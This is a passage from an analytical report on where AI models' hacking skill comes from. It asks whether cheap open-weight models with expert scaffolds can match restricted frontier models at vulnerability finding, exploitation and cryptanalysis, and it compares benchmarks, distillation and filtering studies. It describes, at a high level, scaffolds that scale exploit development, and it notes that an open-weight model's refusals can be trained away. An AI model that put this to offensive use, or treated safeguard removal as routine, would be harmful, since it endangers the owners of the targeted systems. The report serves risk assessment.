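### OpenAI's attempt with gpt-oss

OpenAI's experiment before the release of its open-weight model gpt-oss was better funded than any of these, but its cyber training achieved less. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) set out to imitate an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning system to train the larger version of gpt-oss (about 120 billion parameters) on 264 CTF puzzles of high-school, university and unclassified difficulty. Then they tested it on professional-level puzzles.

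The trained model scored slightly higher than the original on the professional puzzles, but the difference was within the margin of error, and both scored below o3. The team also tested the models on five small cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to chain several steps together. Without hints, every model, including o3, scored zero.

Wallace and colleagues had gpt-oss copy successful trajectories from a predecessor of o3, but this brought no improvement. Having the model propose several next steps and pick the best helped a little. None of these extra methods added more than four percentage points. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts might be feasible when searching downloaded code, but hardly when trying to stay unnoticed on someone else's network.

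The difference from the TU Wien result has several likely causes. One is that OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively with reinforcement learning, so it could already use tools and work through a long task. Small models without this training are easier to improve. According to Wallace and colleagues, most of gpt-oss's remaining failures were general, such as managing time poorly and giving up on a promising approach too soon, and hacking puzzles may be an inefficient way to fix them.

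The breadth of the training and test tasks also matters. TU Wien's model practised on ten families of weakness and was tested mostly on new variants of the same families. OpenAI's practised on 264 puzzles in code-breaking, web applications, forensics and other areas, and was then tested on a harder set. That test was closer to the Docker scenario than to the other 11. If gpt-oss had practised one kind of attack on thousands of generated machines, it might well have mastered it, but OpenAI would have learned little about the worst an attacker could do.

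The tests also differed. Normann and colleagues chose a task that Opus 4.7 solved every time, so the small model could come close to Opus's score by solving that task reliably. A harder test could have shown a larger gap between them.

OpenAI's negative result doesn't establish an upper limit on what expert training can achieve, though. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training set was small and contained no previously unknown flaws in real software, and that their scaffold was simple. The experiment does show that money, skilled trainers and a stronger teacher aren't enough on their own.

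### Whose skill did the models learn?

The claim that experts can train a model to attack suggests that people supply the skill. In most of these experiments, much of it came from another model:

| Study | Model trained | Source of the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Normann and colleagues | Qwen3 4B | DeepSeek V4 Flash, then the model's own practice |
| Zhuo and colleagues, CTF-Dojo | Qwen3, up to 32B | Qwen3-Coder and DeepSeek-V3, helped by human write-ups |
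| Zhuo and colleagues, Cyber-Zero | Qwen3, up to 32B | DeepSeek-V3, working from human write-ups |
| Wallace and colleagues | gpt-oss | The model's own practice; separately, a forerunner of o3 |
| Muzsai and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | The model's own practice |
| Wei and colleagues | Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | The model's own successes |

The student models performed close to their teachers' level. TU Wien's model fell a little short of DeepSeek V4 Flash, and Cyber-Zero's best model roughly matched DeepSeek-V3, which had produced its training data. These studies show that trainers can transfer a skill from a larger model to a smaller one, but not that experts can train a capable attacker without access to strong models.

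Human work still mattered in these studies. At TU Wien, people chose the ten families, built the practice machines and checked that the answers hadn't leaked into the training. In CTF-Dojo, giving the teachers human write-ups as hints raised their success by up to 64% in relative terms, so some of the skill the students copied came indirectly from humans. Kong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Pentest-R1*, relied on human experts more directly. They collected more than 500 walkthroughs in which people explained how they had broken into practice machines, used a language model to fill in the reasoning behind each command, and checked the result by hand. After training on these and then practising on CTF puzzles, their model succeeded on 24.2% of the tasks in the AutoPenBench benchmark. Among the models they compared, only Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did better. A model can evidently learn something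 from human records, but this one was still far from a dependable attacker.

A model can also improve without a teacher. Wei and colleagues, whose work OpenAI partly funded, had a 32-billion-parameter model attempt 54 high-school puzzles once each, then trained it on its 33 successful attempts. The model then did better on other puzzles from the same competition. Longer training made its attempts more alike, which reduced the benefit of trying repeatedly. The paper's best-known figure, an improvement of more than 40% for under $36 of computing, came mainly from letting the model retry and rewrite its own instructions after each failure, which requires no training. This helps an attacker, but mostly by making better use of skill the model already had.

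The strongest result on real software comes from *Feyospace-v1* (Li, W and colleagues, 2026), which reports that a seven-person team post-trained an open-weight model that solved 63.24% of CyberGym, ranking tenth on the benchmark's leaderboard on 1 September 2026. This team also used teacher models, which were closed.

How much restrictions affect a would-be trainer therefore depends on which teacher model they need. TU Wien's teacher was open-weight, so no restriction on closed models would have stopped that work. But open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months, so a trainer who wants the newest skills has to get them from a closed model or from experts.

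## Where does a frontier model's hacking skill come from?

Trainers can copy hacking skill from a closed model, but that doesn't explain how the closed model acquired it. Its developer may have deliberately trained it to hack, using tasks that security experts built. Or it may have become good at hacking because it became good at programming. If programming ability is enough, every developer that improves its coding assistant will also make it better at hacking, even without intending to.

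### Hacking as a by-product

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, its researchers argued that the model's hacking skill was a by-product of general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, meaning the ability to work for a long time without help. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that they "did not explicitly train" the model to find and exploit flaws.

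Their method makes this plausible. They put a program and its source code in an isolated container and gave the model about a paragraph of instructions to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where it might go wrong, ran the program to check, and added debugging code when it needed to see more, as a programmer does when hunting an ordinary bug. One flaw it found, in the video software FFmpeg, appears only when a single frame contains 65,536 slices, where a normal video has a handful. A fuzzer will almost never produce such a frame, but a careful reader of the code can notice that two counters have different sizes.

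Mythos Preview was an abrupt improvement over Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, but it turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. They also ran both models once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source projects. Opus 4.6 caused one crash at the third of five severity levels and none higher. Mythos Preview reached the fifth level, full control of what the program does next, on ten targets. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, a review of about fifteen benchmarks, also found a major advance in exploit development.

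A jump like that looks like the result of special training, but a general gain in reliability could produce it too. If an exploit takes n steps and the model gets each one right with probability q, then:

chance of a working exploit = qⁿ

If writing an exploit takes 20 steps and the model has an 80% chance of getting each one right, it succeeds about 1% of the time. At 98% per step, it succeeds 67% of the time. These numbers are invented, and real models can go back and correct mistakes, but the example shows how a model that becomes somewhat more careful at everything can go from almost never writing an exploit to doing it regularly.

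A model that wasn't "explicitly" trained to hack could still have learned how during training, though. Pretraining text contains published exploits, and a programming curriculum may well include security bugs to repair. Carlini and colleagues are right that a previously unknown flaw can't have been in the training data, but the model could still have learned that kind of flaw from thousands of published examples. Anthropic also has a reason to prefer this account, since creating a dangerous ability by accident reflects better on a developer than building it deliberately.

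### What OpenAI's cyber training added

OpenAI has been more open about training for security work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2-Codex* (2025) listed stronger cybersecurity among the gains from optimising a model for programming. Two months later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026) described the new version as the first model the company had directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities. Its score on CTF tasks rose by ten percentage points, but so did other scores that have no obvious connection with vulnerabilities:

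| Test | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF tasks | 67.7% | 67.4% | 77.6% |
| Working at a command line (Terminal-Bench 2.0) | 62.2% | 64.0% | 77.3% |
| Using a desktop computer (OSWorld-Verified) | 37.9% | 38.2% | 64.7% |
| Software engineering (SWE-Bench Pro) | 55.6% | 56.4% | 56.8% |

The vulnerability training may therefore explain little of the CTF gain. The table also fits poorly with a simple version of the by-product view. Optimising GPT-5.2 for programming did not raise its CTF score, and when the CTF score rose, the software engineering score hardly changed. Among these three models, hacking improved along with the ability to operate a computer over many steps, not with the ability to write code. Three models are too few to settle the matter, but they suggest that the "autonomy" in Anthropic's explanation accounts for much of the improvement in hacking.

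OpenAI also makes versions of its models for vetted security professionals. Some of the training for these versions adds skill, and some only makes the model refuse less. According to *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI trained the April version, GPT-5.4-Cyber, in additional abilities, such as analysing compiled programs without their source code, and also made it more willing to accept security work.

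OpenAI trained the May preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not mean it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, according to *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber* (2026). In the announcement's example, the ordinary GPT-5.5 declined to write an exploit for a published flaw. With the settings for vetted users, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit but would not try it on a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote it and tried it on a live target. A user who saw only the ordinary version's refusal could not have told whether it was able to write the exploit.

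In June OpenAI replaced this preview with a full version, which Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) described as both more permissive and more capable. This gives the nearest thing to a controlled comparison, because the company published scores for GPT-5.5 with and without the extra training. OpenAI gave the CyberGym result, and Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reported all three:

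| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (reproducing known flaws) | 81.8% | 85.6% | 21% |
| ExploitGym (exploiting known flaws) | 25.95% | 39.5% | 18% |
| SEC-bench Pro (a further security benchmark) | 63.1% | 69.8% | 18% |

The score rose by half on ExploitGym, where GPT-5.5 had far more room to improve, and by four points on CyberGym. On each benchmark, the full version solved about a fifth of the tasks that GPT-5.5 had failed. Some of those failures may have been refusals, but probably not many, since OpenAI hadn't expected the more permissive preview to beat GPT-5.5 on every test. So specialised training by a well-funded developer clearly helped, but GPT-5.5 could already do most of what GPT-5.5-Cyber could do on these benchmarks.

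The effect of cyber training is harder to isolate in the newest version. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Cyber* (November 2026) presents a model trained to find and validate exploitable vulnerabilities. With the same scaffold, the model turned 948 Linux flaws into working exploits, against 166 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI figures in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). However, Riley's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) reported that OpenAI built the model on a newer general model, GPT-6 Astra, so the comparison mixes the effects of a better general model and more cyber training. Astra's score on the same Linux flaws would separate the two.

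Scores from different announcements don't help either. Bot Mutiny reports a score of 32.1% on ExploitGym for GPT-5.6 Cyber, lower than the 39.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, so OpenAI probably changed the test conditions between the two announcements.

### Trying to take the skill out

If training can add hacking skill, a developer might try to leave it out. Teaching the model to refuse is easier, but it protects an open-weight model only weakly, because anyone who downloads the model can train it to stop refusing, as OpenAI did with its own models. Adding a skill that the model never learned is harder than removing its refusals.

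The American company Reflection tried both approaches with Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that the company excluded offensive hacking material from the training data, including collections of exploits, malware source code and descriptions of attackers' methods. The company also trained the model to refuse harmful requests about hacking.

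It isn't clear how much of the training the exclusion covered. Reflection describes pretraining filters for duplicates, personal data and sexual content, but leaves filters for particular harms to future models. The company may therefore have removed offensive-security material mainly from the later stages, after Beam had been trained on whatever the web contains about hacking.

Reflection then tested Beam on 50 unpublished CTF tasks from the security-testing company Irregular. Forty tested single skills, and ten required a long attack with several stages. Beam could issue up to 1,000 commands per task. It solved 9 of the 14 easy tasks and about half of the 21 medium ones, but failed the only expert-level task. It solved the second-highest number of hard tasks among the models tested. Overall, it beat every other Western open-weight model in the comparison but scored below the leading open-weight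 models. Reflection ran these tests itself, using a scaffold it had not tuned for security work.

Beam missed five of the easy tasks, while most of the other models solved all or nearly all of them, yet it did better than most on the hard ones. The filter could explain this, because easy tasks tend to require knowing a standard technique, which is what a collection of exploits contains, while hard ones require more reasoning. But Beam may also have refused some easy tasks because they looked like attacks, or Reflection's scaffold may have worked poorly. Only a second Beam, trained the same way on unfiltered data, would show what the filter removed. The scores do show that, with the filter as Reflection applied it, Beam could still break into a good number of unfamiliar systems.

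Anthropic also tried to reduce cyber ability while training Claude Opus 4.7. That model still solved every scenario in the Linux test that TU Wien used for its 4-billion-parameter model. Gaining administrator rights on a badly configured machine is a fairly basic skill, so the training may have done more to reduce harder skills such as exploit writing. Again, it would be useful to compare Opus 4.7 with the same model trained without the reduction.

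Filtering is difficult because attackers and defenders learn from much of the same material. A good bug report explains which input triggers the flaw and why, so that a programmer can fix it. Comparing the repaired code with the old version shows where the mistake was. A developer that removed all of this from the training data would get a model that was bad at fixing security flaws and probably worse at debugging in general. Carlini and colleagues say the same improvements that made Mythos Preview better at patching flaws also made it better at exploiting them.

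The results support this argument more clearly for finding flaws than for exploiting them. Opus 4.6 was good at finding and fixing flaws, and Firefox's developers confirmed all 112 bugs that Anthropic sent them from the model. But it almost never succeeded at developing exploits on its own. A model can therefore be useful for defense without being good at writing exploits, which gives a developer something specific to leave out, such as techniques for getting past a system's memory protections.

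Mythos Preview is evidence against relying on that gap. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the model became excellent at writing exploits without being explicitly trained to. Filtering might therefore hold back one model but fail with a more capable successor. Even a model that only finds flaws is valuable to an attacker who can write the exploit or hire someone to do it.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

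The strongest evidence that a model can do more than repeat expert technique comes from cryptanalysis, the search for ways to break encryption and related methods. Carlini and colleagues had mostly looked for programmers' mistakes, but in cryptanalysis the weakness can be in the mathematics itself, so it affects everyone who uses the method.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two attacks that Mythos Preview devised for about $100,000 each. One is on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method that had survived two years of expert review. For HAWK's smallest key size, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The other is on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher, with 7 of the usual 10 rounds of scrambling. It is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best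 attack of its type but still far too slow to use. Neither attack affected any system in use. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, describes the two as very different in quality.

People contributed less cryptographic expertise than one might expect. The researcher who supervised the HAWK work knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in that branch of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on things like keeping track of ideas. For AES, a researcher built the scaffold and then had to prompt the model to continue, because it kept concluding that there was nothing left to find in such a well-studied cipher. The prompts contained encouragement, such as "we are not looking for low hanging fruit", but no cryptography.

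The model still relied on a great deal of earlier work by human experts. Researchers had already proved that a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's mathematics would permit an attack, and the model found such a symmetry. The AES attack improved on a long line of published papers. People also chose the targets and checked the answers. Two researchers took nearly a month to become confident in an AES attack that the model had found in a week. The model needed published human knowledge, but that knowledge was available to anyone, so it can't explain why one model could use it and another could not.

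On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both are moving their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

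Two companies made the discovery independently, which suggests that it did not depend on one laboratory's private data or one gifted employee. But the companies are withholding their methods and did not describe what the researchers contributed, so the models may have worked almost alone, as with AES, or specialists may have guided them closely.

No comparable finding from a cheaper model is publicly known, and outsiders can't yet give one the same task because the companies haven't named the affected algorithms. The best available comparison is *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from 191 cryptographic methods, mostly entries in US government competitions. Three of the researchers work at Anthropic. A program checks each attack by running it, so a model gets no credit for a plausible description.

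Mythos 5, a later version of Mythos Preview, broke 42 of the 49 methods with known practical attacks, and the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 broke 32. The researchers knew of no practical attack on the other 142 methods, but each of the five models tested, including GLM-5.2, broke at least six of them at full strength. Some of these attacks relied on gaps in a method's specification. The most striking new attack recovers the full secret key of an encryption method called SpoC. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5, a cheaper closed model from Anthropic, each found it independently.

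Cheaper models can therefore do some original cryptanalysis. But most of the methods they broke had dropped out of a competition early, and some had received little attention since. It is much harder to find a weakness in cryptography that the internet depends on and that experts have studied for years, and only unreleased frontier models are known to have helped with that.

### How much the data explains

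A frontier model's hacking skill draws on published human knowledge, and specialised training adds a useful but limited amount of skill. General ability best explains the large jumps, including the rise from two Firefox exploits to 181 without explicit training, and cryptographic results that the supervising researchers could barely check.

The most important uncertainty is what developers count as general training. Anthropic's account would be much less striking if the programming tasks Mythos Preview practised on included thousands of security bugs. A list of those tasks, or a comparison between two otherwise identical models trained with and without them, would answer most of the question. Developers have good commercial and security reasons to keep such details private, since a list of the tasks that produce hacking skill would help others reproduce it.

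## Can cheap models match a restricted one at finding and exploiting flaws?

Restricting a frontier model denies attackers only what they can't get from cheaper alternatives, however the model acquired its hacking skill. The best-documented comparison began in April 2026, when Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners but published details of a few flaws the model had found. Other companies could then test widely available models on the same flaws.

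### What Anthropic reported

Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Outsiders couldn't check most of them, because maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% and Anthropic was withholding details of the rest. Security contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports by hand and agreed exactly with its severity ratings in 89% of them.

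Two of the published flaws became the standard test. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let a remote attacker crash the machine. A 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a related system, let anyone on the internet take full control of a server running its file-sharing service. Carlini and colleagues describe the OpenBSD flaw as quite subtle and the FreeBSD flaw as relatively simple.

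To find the flaws, the team had the model rank each file by how likely it was to contain one, then assigned separate copies to the most promising files. A final copy checked whether each report was real and important. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and produced the 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. The run that found that flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be. On FreeBSD, Mythos Preview also wrote a working exploit with no human help after the first request. Another company had got Opus 4.6 to exploit the same flaw, but only with human guidance.

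### AISLE's test on isolated code

Stanislav Fort published the best-known reply, *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* (2026), within two days. Fort founded AISLE, which runs an AI system for finding and fixing flaws, so it gains if customers believe the system matters more than the model.

Fort extracted the function that contained the FreeBSD flaw, added background on where its input came from, and asked eight small or cheap models to assess it. Each model answered a single request without tools, and all eight spotted the flaw. The smallest, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20b, uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters at a time.

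The models' results differed much more on the OpenBSD flaw. Only the larger GPT-OSS-120b recovered the full reasoning behind it, and Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, recovered part. Qwen3 32B, which had rated the FreeBSD flaw's severity perfectly, classified the OpenBSD code as robust. On a third test, a harmless snippet that looked vulnerable, GPT-OSS-20b gave the right answer, while many larger closed models did not. Fort calls this uneven pattern a "jagged frontier" and concludes that no single model is best at security work.

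A reader, Chase Brower, then gave GPT-OSS-20b the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort repeated the check with six models, running each three times on both versions:

| Model | Found the flaw in the original code | Judged the repaired code correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
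| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The two columns measure different things:

sensitivity = flawed samples reported ÷ all flawed samples

specificity = sound samples passed ÷ all sound samples

Together the six models flagged all of the vulnerable code (100% sensitivity) but correctly cleared safe code in 6 of 18 cases (33% specificity). A program that called every piece of code vulnerable would also have 100% sensitivity, so that score means little on its own. However, the models did explain the right mistake in the original code.

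Low specificity produces many false alarms in a large codebase, because almost all of the code is sound. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and ten contain a flaw. A model with perfect sensitivity and 33% specificity would flag all ten, plus about 6,700 sound functions. At 99% specificity, it would still flag about 100 sound functions, or ten for every real flaw. The models would probably do better on ordinary code than on the repaired function, which is unusually hard to judge because it looks almost the same as the flawed one. False alarms are also less of a problem for an attacker than for a defender, because the attacker can stop at the first exploitable flaw.

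### Finding the flaw without being told where to look

Fort may have already done the hardest part by isolating the function. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested this by giving five models first the whole file and then only the function, eight times each. Semgrep sells code-scanning software, so it too has a stake in the answer.

For four of the models, this table gives the number of attempts, out of eight, in which the model's main finding was in the right function and explained a substantial part of how the flaw worked (for OpenBSD, at least two of its three components):

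| Model | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function only | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, function only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 0 | 6 | 1 | 8 |

The fifth model, DeepSeek R1, was erratic, and at least once described the OpenBSD flaw correctly before concluding that the code was safe. Locating the code clearly made a large difference for expensive models as well as cheap ones. Qwen3.6-plus did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

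But eight attempts can't rule out a low success rate. A model with a 5% chance of finding the flaw would fail eight times in a row about two-thirds of the time, and Anthropic had made a thousand attempts on OpenBSD. Semgrep didn't test Mythos Preview, and Carlini and colleagues give no success rate for it on the file in question, so the two results don't show how much better it was. A third company, Vidoc Security, had more success with the same public models. In its *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both reproduced the FreeBSD finding, and Opus 4.6 also reproduced the OpenBSD one, for under $30 per file. Both models only partly reproduced two other findings.

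AISLE responded by building a scanner that needs no hints. Fort's *System Over Model* describes the scanner as a deliberately simple program that sends every file in a codebase to a small model. The model first writes a briefing on what the file does and where untrusted input enters. The program then sends a second request to find flaws, and runs several more rounds to try to reject each finding. The scanner never runs the code it examines.

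Fort tested the scanner on the whole file containing the FreeBSD flaw. Three of the models had also taken part in the earlier test on the isolated function. Their sensitivity fell from 9 out of 9 to 6 out of 9, meaning they missed the real flaw more often, but their specificity rose from 5 out of 9 to 8 out of 9, meaning they raised fewer false alarms about the repaired one. Fort counted only false alarms about this flaw, not anything else the scanner reported in the file.

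Fort then ran GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest model at the time, on the about 35,000 files in the kernel, or core, of the FreeBSD operating system. Hundreds of findings passed the scanner's own checks. Fort reviewed the 30 to 40 highest-ranked findings with help from coding assistants, and several were real bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one, and the security team was still assessing a memory flaw that had apparently been there for 26 years. All of AISLE's experiments with the scanner cost under $100 in model fees, not counting the reviewers' time.

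In *System Over Model, Tested*, a security trainer who writes as clearbluejar reran the scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models. Gemma 4 31B produced 30 findings that passed every check, but only one was real, and it wasn't the known flaw. Gemma had dismissed the known flaw on the basis of a safety check that wasn't in the code, though it caught the flaw in all 17 further scans of the same file. Clearbluejar then added a stage that checked whether an attacker could reach the suspect code, which cut the 30 findings to five and kept the known flaw in all five trials. An expert can therefore remove many of a small model's false alarms by improving the scaffold.

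The critics' best remaining point is that AISLE and clearbluejar both tested the scanner on the simpler flaw. Fort's results for the scanner don't include the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, which had separated the models in the first study. Fort also says the scanner would probably miss most of the 15 flaws AISLE had earlier found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

AISLE's full product offers stronger evidence. AISLE says it has found more than 200 flaws with widely available or open-source-derived models. It contrasts this with Mythos Preview's results on curl, a heavily audited data-transfer tool, where one of the five issues Mythos Preview reported was a real flaw, of low severity. But AISLE has used a range of models, including Anthropic's, so its record supports the claim that public models in a good system can rival Mythos Preview at finding flaws, but not the claim that tiny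 models can.

Epoch AI also judged it unclear how much better Mythos Preview was than earlier models at finding flaws. In May 2026, 21 large organisations reported 262% more serious vulnerabilities than the 2025 average, but companies had also started spending far more on looking for them. Epoch AI saw a clearer advantage in Mythos Preview's lower rate of false alarms. It attributed the lower rate partly to the model's skill at writing exploits, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real.

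### Turning a flaw into an exploit

AISLE tested exploitation only by asking the models questions. Fort told them which defences applied to the FreeBSD flaw, and they could describe a suitable general approach. None proposed Mythos Preview's solution to the last practical obstacle. Several suggested alternatives, but Fort didn't test them. He accepts that models like Mythos Preview are better at this inventive step, but expects the gap to narrow once smaller models have tools.

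Lee and Brumley's *ExploitBench* (2026) gave nine models tools and the same scaffold. The benchmark uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and automatically checks how far each attempt gets. A model first has to trigger the flaw, then gain some control inside V8's sandbox, a walled-off area of memory. It then has to escape the sandbox and finally run arbitrary code.

The cheaper models, including Kimi and GLM, mostly stalled before gaining control inside the sandbox. Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini got that far but rarely escaped it. Mythos Preview escaped on 21 of the 41 flaws and reached full control on 18. Because the scaffold was identical, the difference came from the models. A better scaffold may help a little. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) mentions one other model that reached full control, on two flaws,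 using a proprietary scaffold. Cheng and colleagues work at Anthropic and ran the Claude models themselves, though the benchmark's creators checked the results.

Closed models have since passed Mythos Preview on this test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% for the new model, but noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that it scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The new flaws may be harder, or the model may have seen material about the old ones in training.

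### DoGNAVY-Exploit

*ExploitGym* covers more kinds of software: ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, a description of a known flaw and an input that triggers it, and must retrieve a secret that it can reach only by running unauthorised code. A second AI agent checks that the exploit used the intended flaw and not an easier one. In the first results, from May 2026, the open-weight GLM-5.1 solved four tasks and Mythos Preview solved 157.

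In November 2026, an expert-built scaffold brought a later GLM model up to the same number. Researchers from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, two universities and the security research group DARKNAVY built the scaffold, which is described in *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). It divides the work into three stages: reproducing the flaw, finding out what control it gives an attacker, and building the full exploit. At each stage, a planning agent proposes up to three routes, other agents try them at the same time, and a controller accepts progress only if a running program demonstrates it. The agents share a record of what worked and what failed, and receive written expert advice for their current stage.

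With this scaffold, GLM-5.3 produced 157 exploits at an average of $20.91 per task, compared with 129 at $35.43 for GPT-5.5:

| Model and scaffold | Tasks attempted | Exploits | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, Claude Code | 869 | 39 | not given |
| GLM-5.2, DoGNAVY-Exploit | 225 | 79 | $4.80 |
| GLM-5.3, Claude Code | 869 | 130 | not given |
| GLM-5.3, DoGNAVY-Exploit | 485 | 157 | $20.91 |
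| GPT-5.5, Codex CLI | 869 | 129 | $35.43 |
| Mythos 5, Claude Code | 869 | 247 | not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex CLI | 869 | 293 | about $147 |

To save money, the team's security experts picked 485 of the 869 tasks for GLM-5.3, and the comparison counts the rest as unsolved. The total of 157 solved tasks is therefore a minimum, but the average cost may be understated if the experts picked tasks that seemed quicker to solve. The team also gave GLM-5.3 eight hours per task, while the other models had six in their public results.

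The scaffold explains less of the result than the headline comparison suggests. In Claude Code, a general-purpose programming scaffold, the open-weight GLM-5.3 had already solved 130 tasks, one more than GPT-5.5, before Wang and colleagues added their expertise.

Even with the expert scaffold, GLM-5.3 had not caught up with the strongest closed models. GPT-5.6 Sol solved almost twice as many tasks, although neither it nor Mythos 5 had a comparable scaffold, and both ran in their developers' ordinary programming tools. More recent models score higher still. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4%, as noze reports, and the restricted GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5%, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* (2026). GLM-5.3's 157 exploits come to 18% of the full set. These percentages probably exaggerate the gap, because OpenAI's own test conditions seem more generous. OpenAI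 reported 26% for GPT-5.5, which solved only 15% in the public results above.

The gap matters more to an attacker who needs to exploit one particular flaw, because they care more about whether the model can do it at all than about the cost. An attacker who has a long list of possible flaws and is happy to exploit any of them gets more for their money from GLM-5.3, the cheap model. If the tasks that Wang and colleagues skipped had cost the average amount and all failed, each GLM-5.3 exploit would have cost about $116, against $239 for GPT-5.5 and $436 for Sol.

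### Easier tests and refusals

Cheap models come closer on less demanding tasks. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, ran models on Cybench, a set of professional-level hacking puzzles, with a limit of $2.10 per attempt. GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% and the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 86.4%. DeepSeek is cheaper per word, but it used its tools about seven times as often, so at that limit each puzzle it solved cost $1.45, compared with $1.16 for GPT-5.5.

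Two newer closed models did far worse. Claude Fable 5 refused every puzzle and scored zero. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 91% of the time and scored 9.4%, though its ExploitGym result shows that it had the skill. A leaderboard that counts refusals as failures can make a cheap model look more skilled than a closed one, but the cheap model is more useful to an attacker who can't get past the refusals.

BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026) has the same problem. It tested models on 100 private websites and web services without giving them the source code. In late November, Claude Opus 5 had solved 22 and the much cheaper DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had solved 21. The Anthropic models tested didn't include Mythos. BB Arena also sells practice environments for training AI models.

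### What a scaffold can supply

A scaffold is most useful for organising a search. It can send a model to every file, repeat unreliable checks and filter the results. Wang and colleagues compared an ordinary programming scaffold with their own expert scaffold on CVE-Bench, a set of 40 web applications with known flaws. When GLM-5.2 received a description of the flaw, it exploited 87.5% with the ordinary scaffold and 100% with the expert one. When it had to find the flaw itself, the expert scaffold helped much more, raising its success rate from 65% to 97.5%.

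A scaffold can also keep a long exploit attempt on course. Wang and colleagues tested GLM-5.3 on 40 ExploitGym tasks, removing one part of their scaffold at a time. The complete system solved 30 tasks. Without the written expert advice, it solved 24 and cost 85% more to run. It solved 24 without the division into stages and 28 without the shared memory. The total fell furthest, to 18, when the system tried routes one after another instead of in parallel, so the part that contributed most was one that any competent software engineer could add without security knowledge.

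The model still has to recognise a subtle flaw when it reads the right code, and work out how to combine several small footholds into full control. On ExploitGym, replacing GLM-5.2 with GLM-5.3 in the same ordinary scaffold more than tripled the number of exploits, from 39 to 130. The expert scaffold at least doubled the older model's total but added only about a fifth to the newer one's, though the team tried it on a different selection of tasks for each model.

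Running Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in DoGNAVY-Exploit on the same 485 tasks would help show whether stronger models gain less from such a scaffold, and so whether expertise can partly substitute for a restricted model.

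## How much does a model help a person attack?

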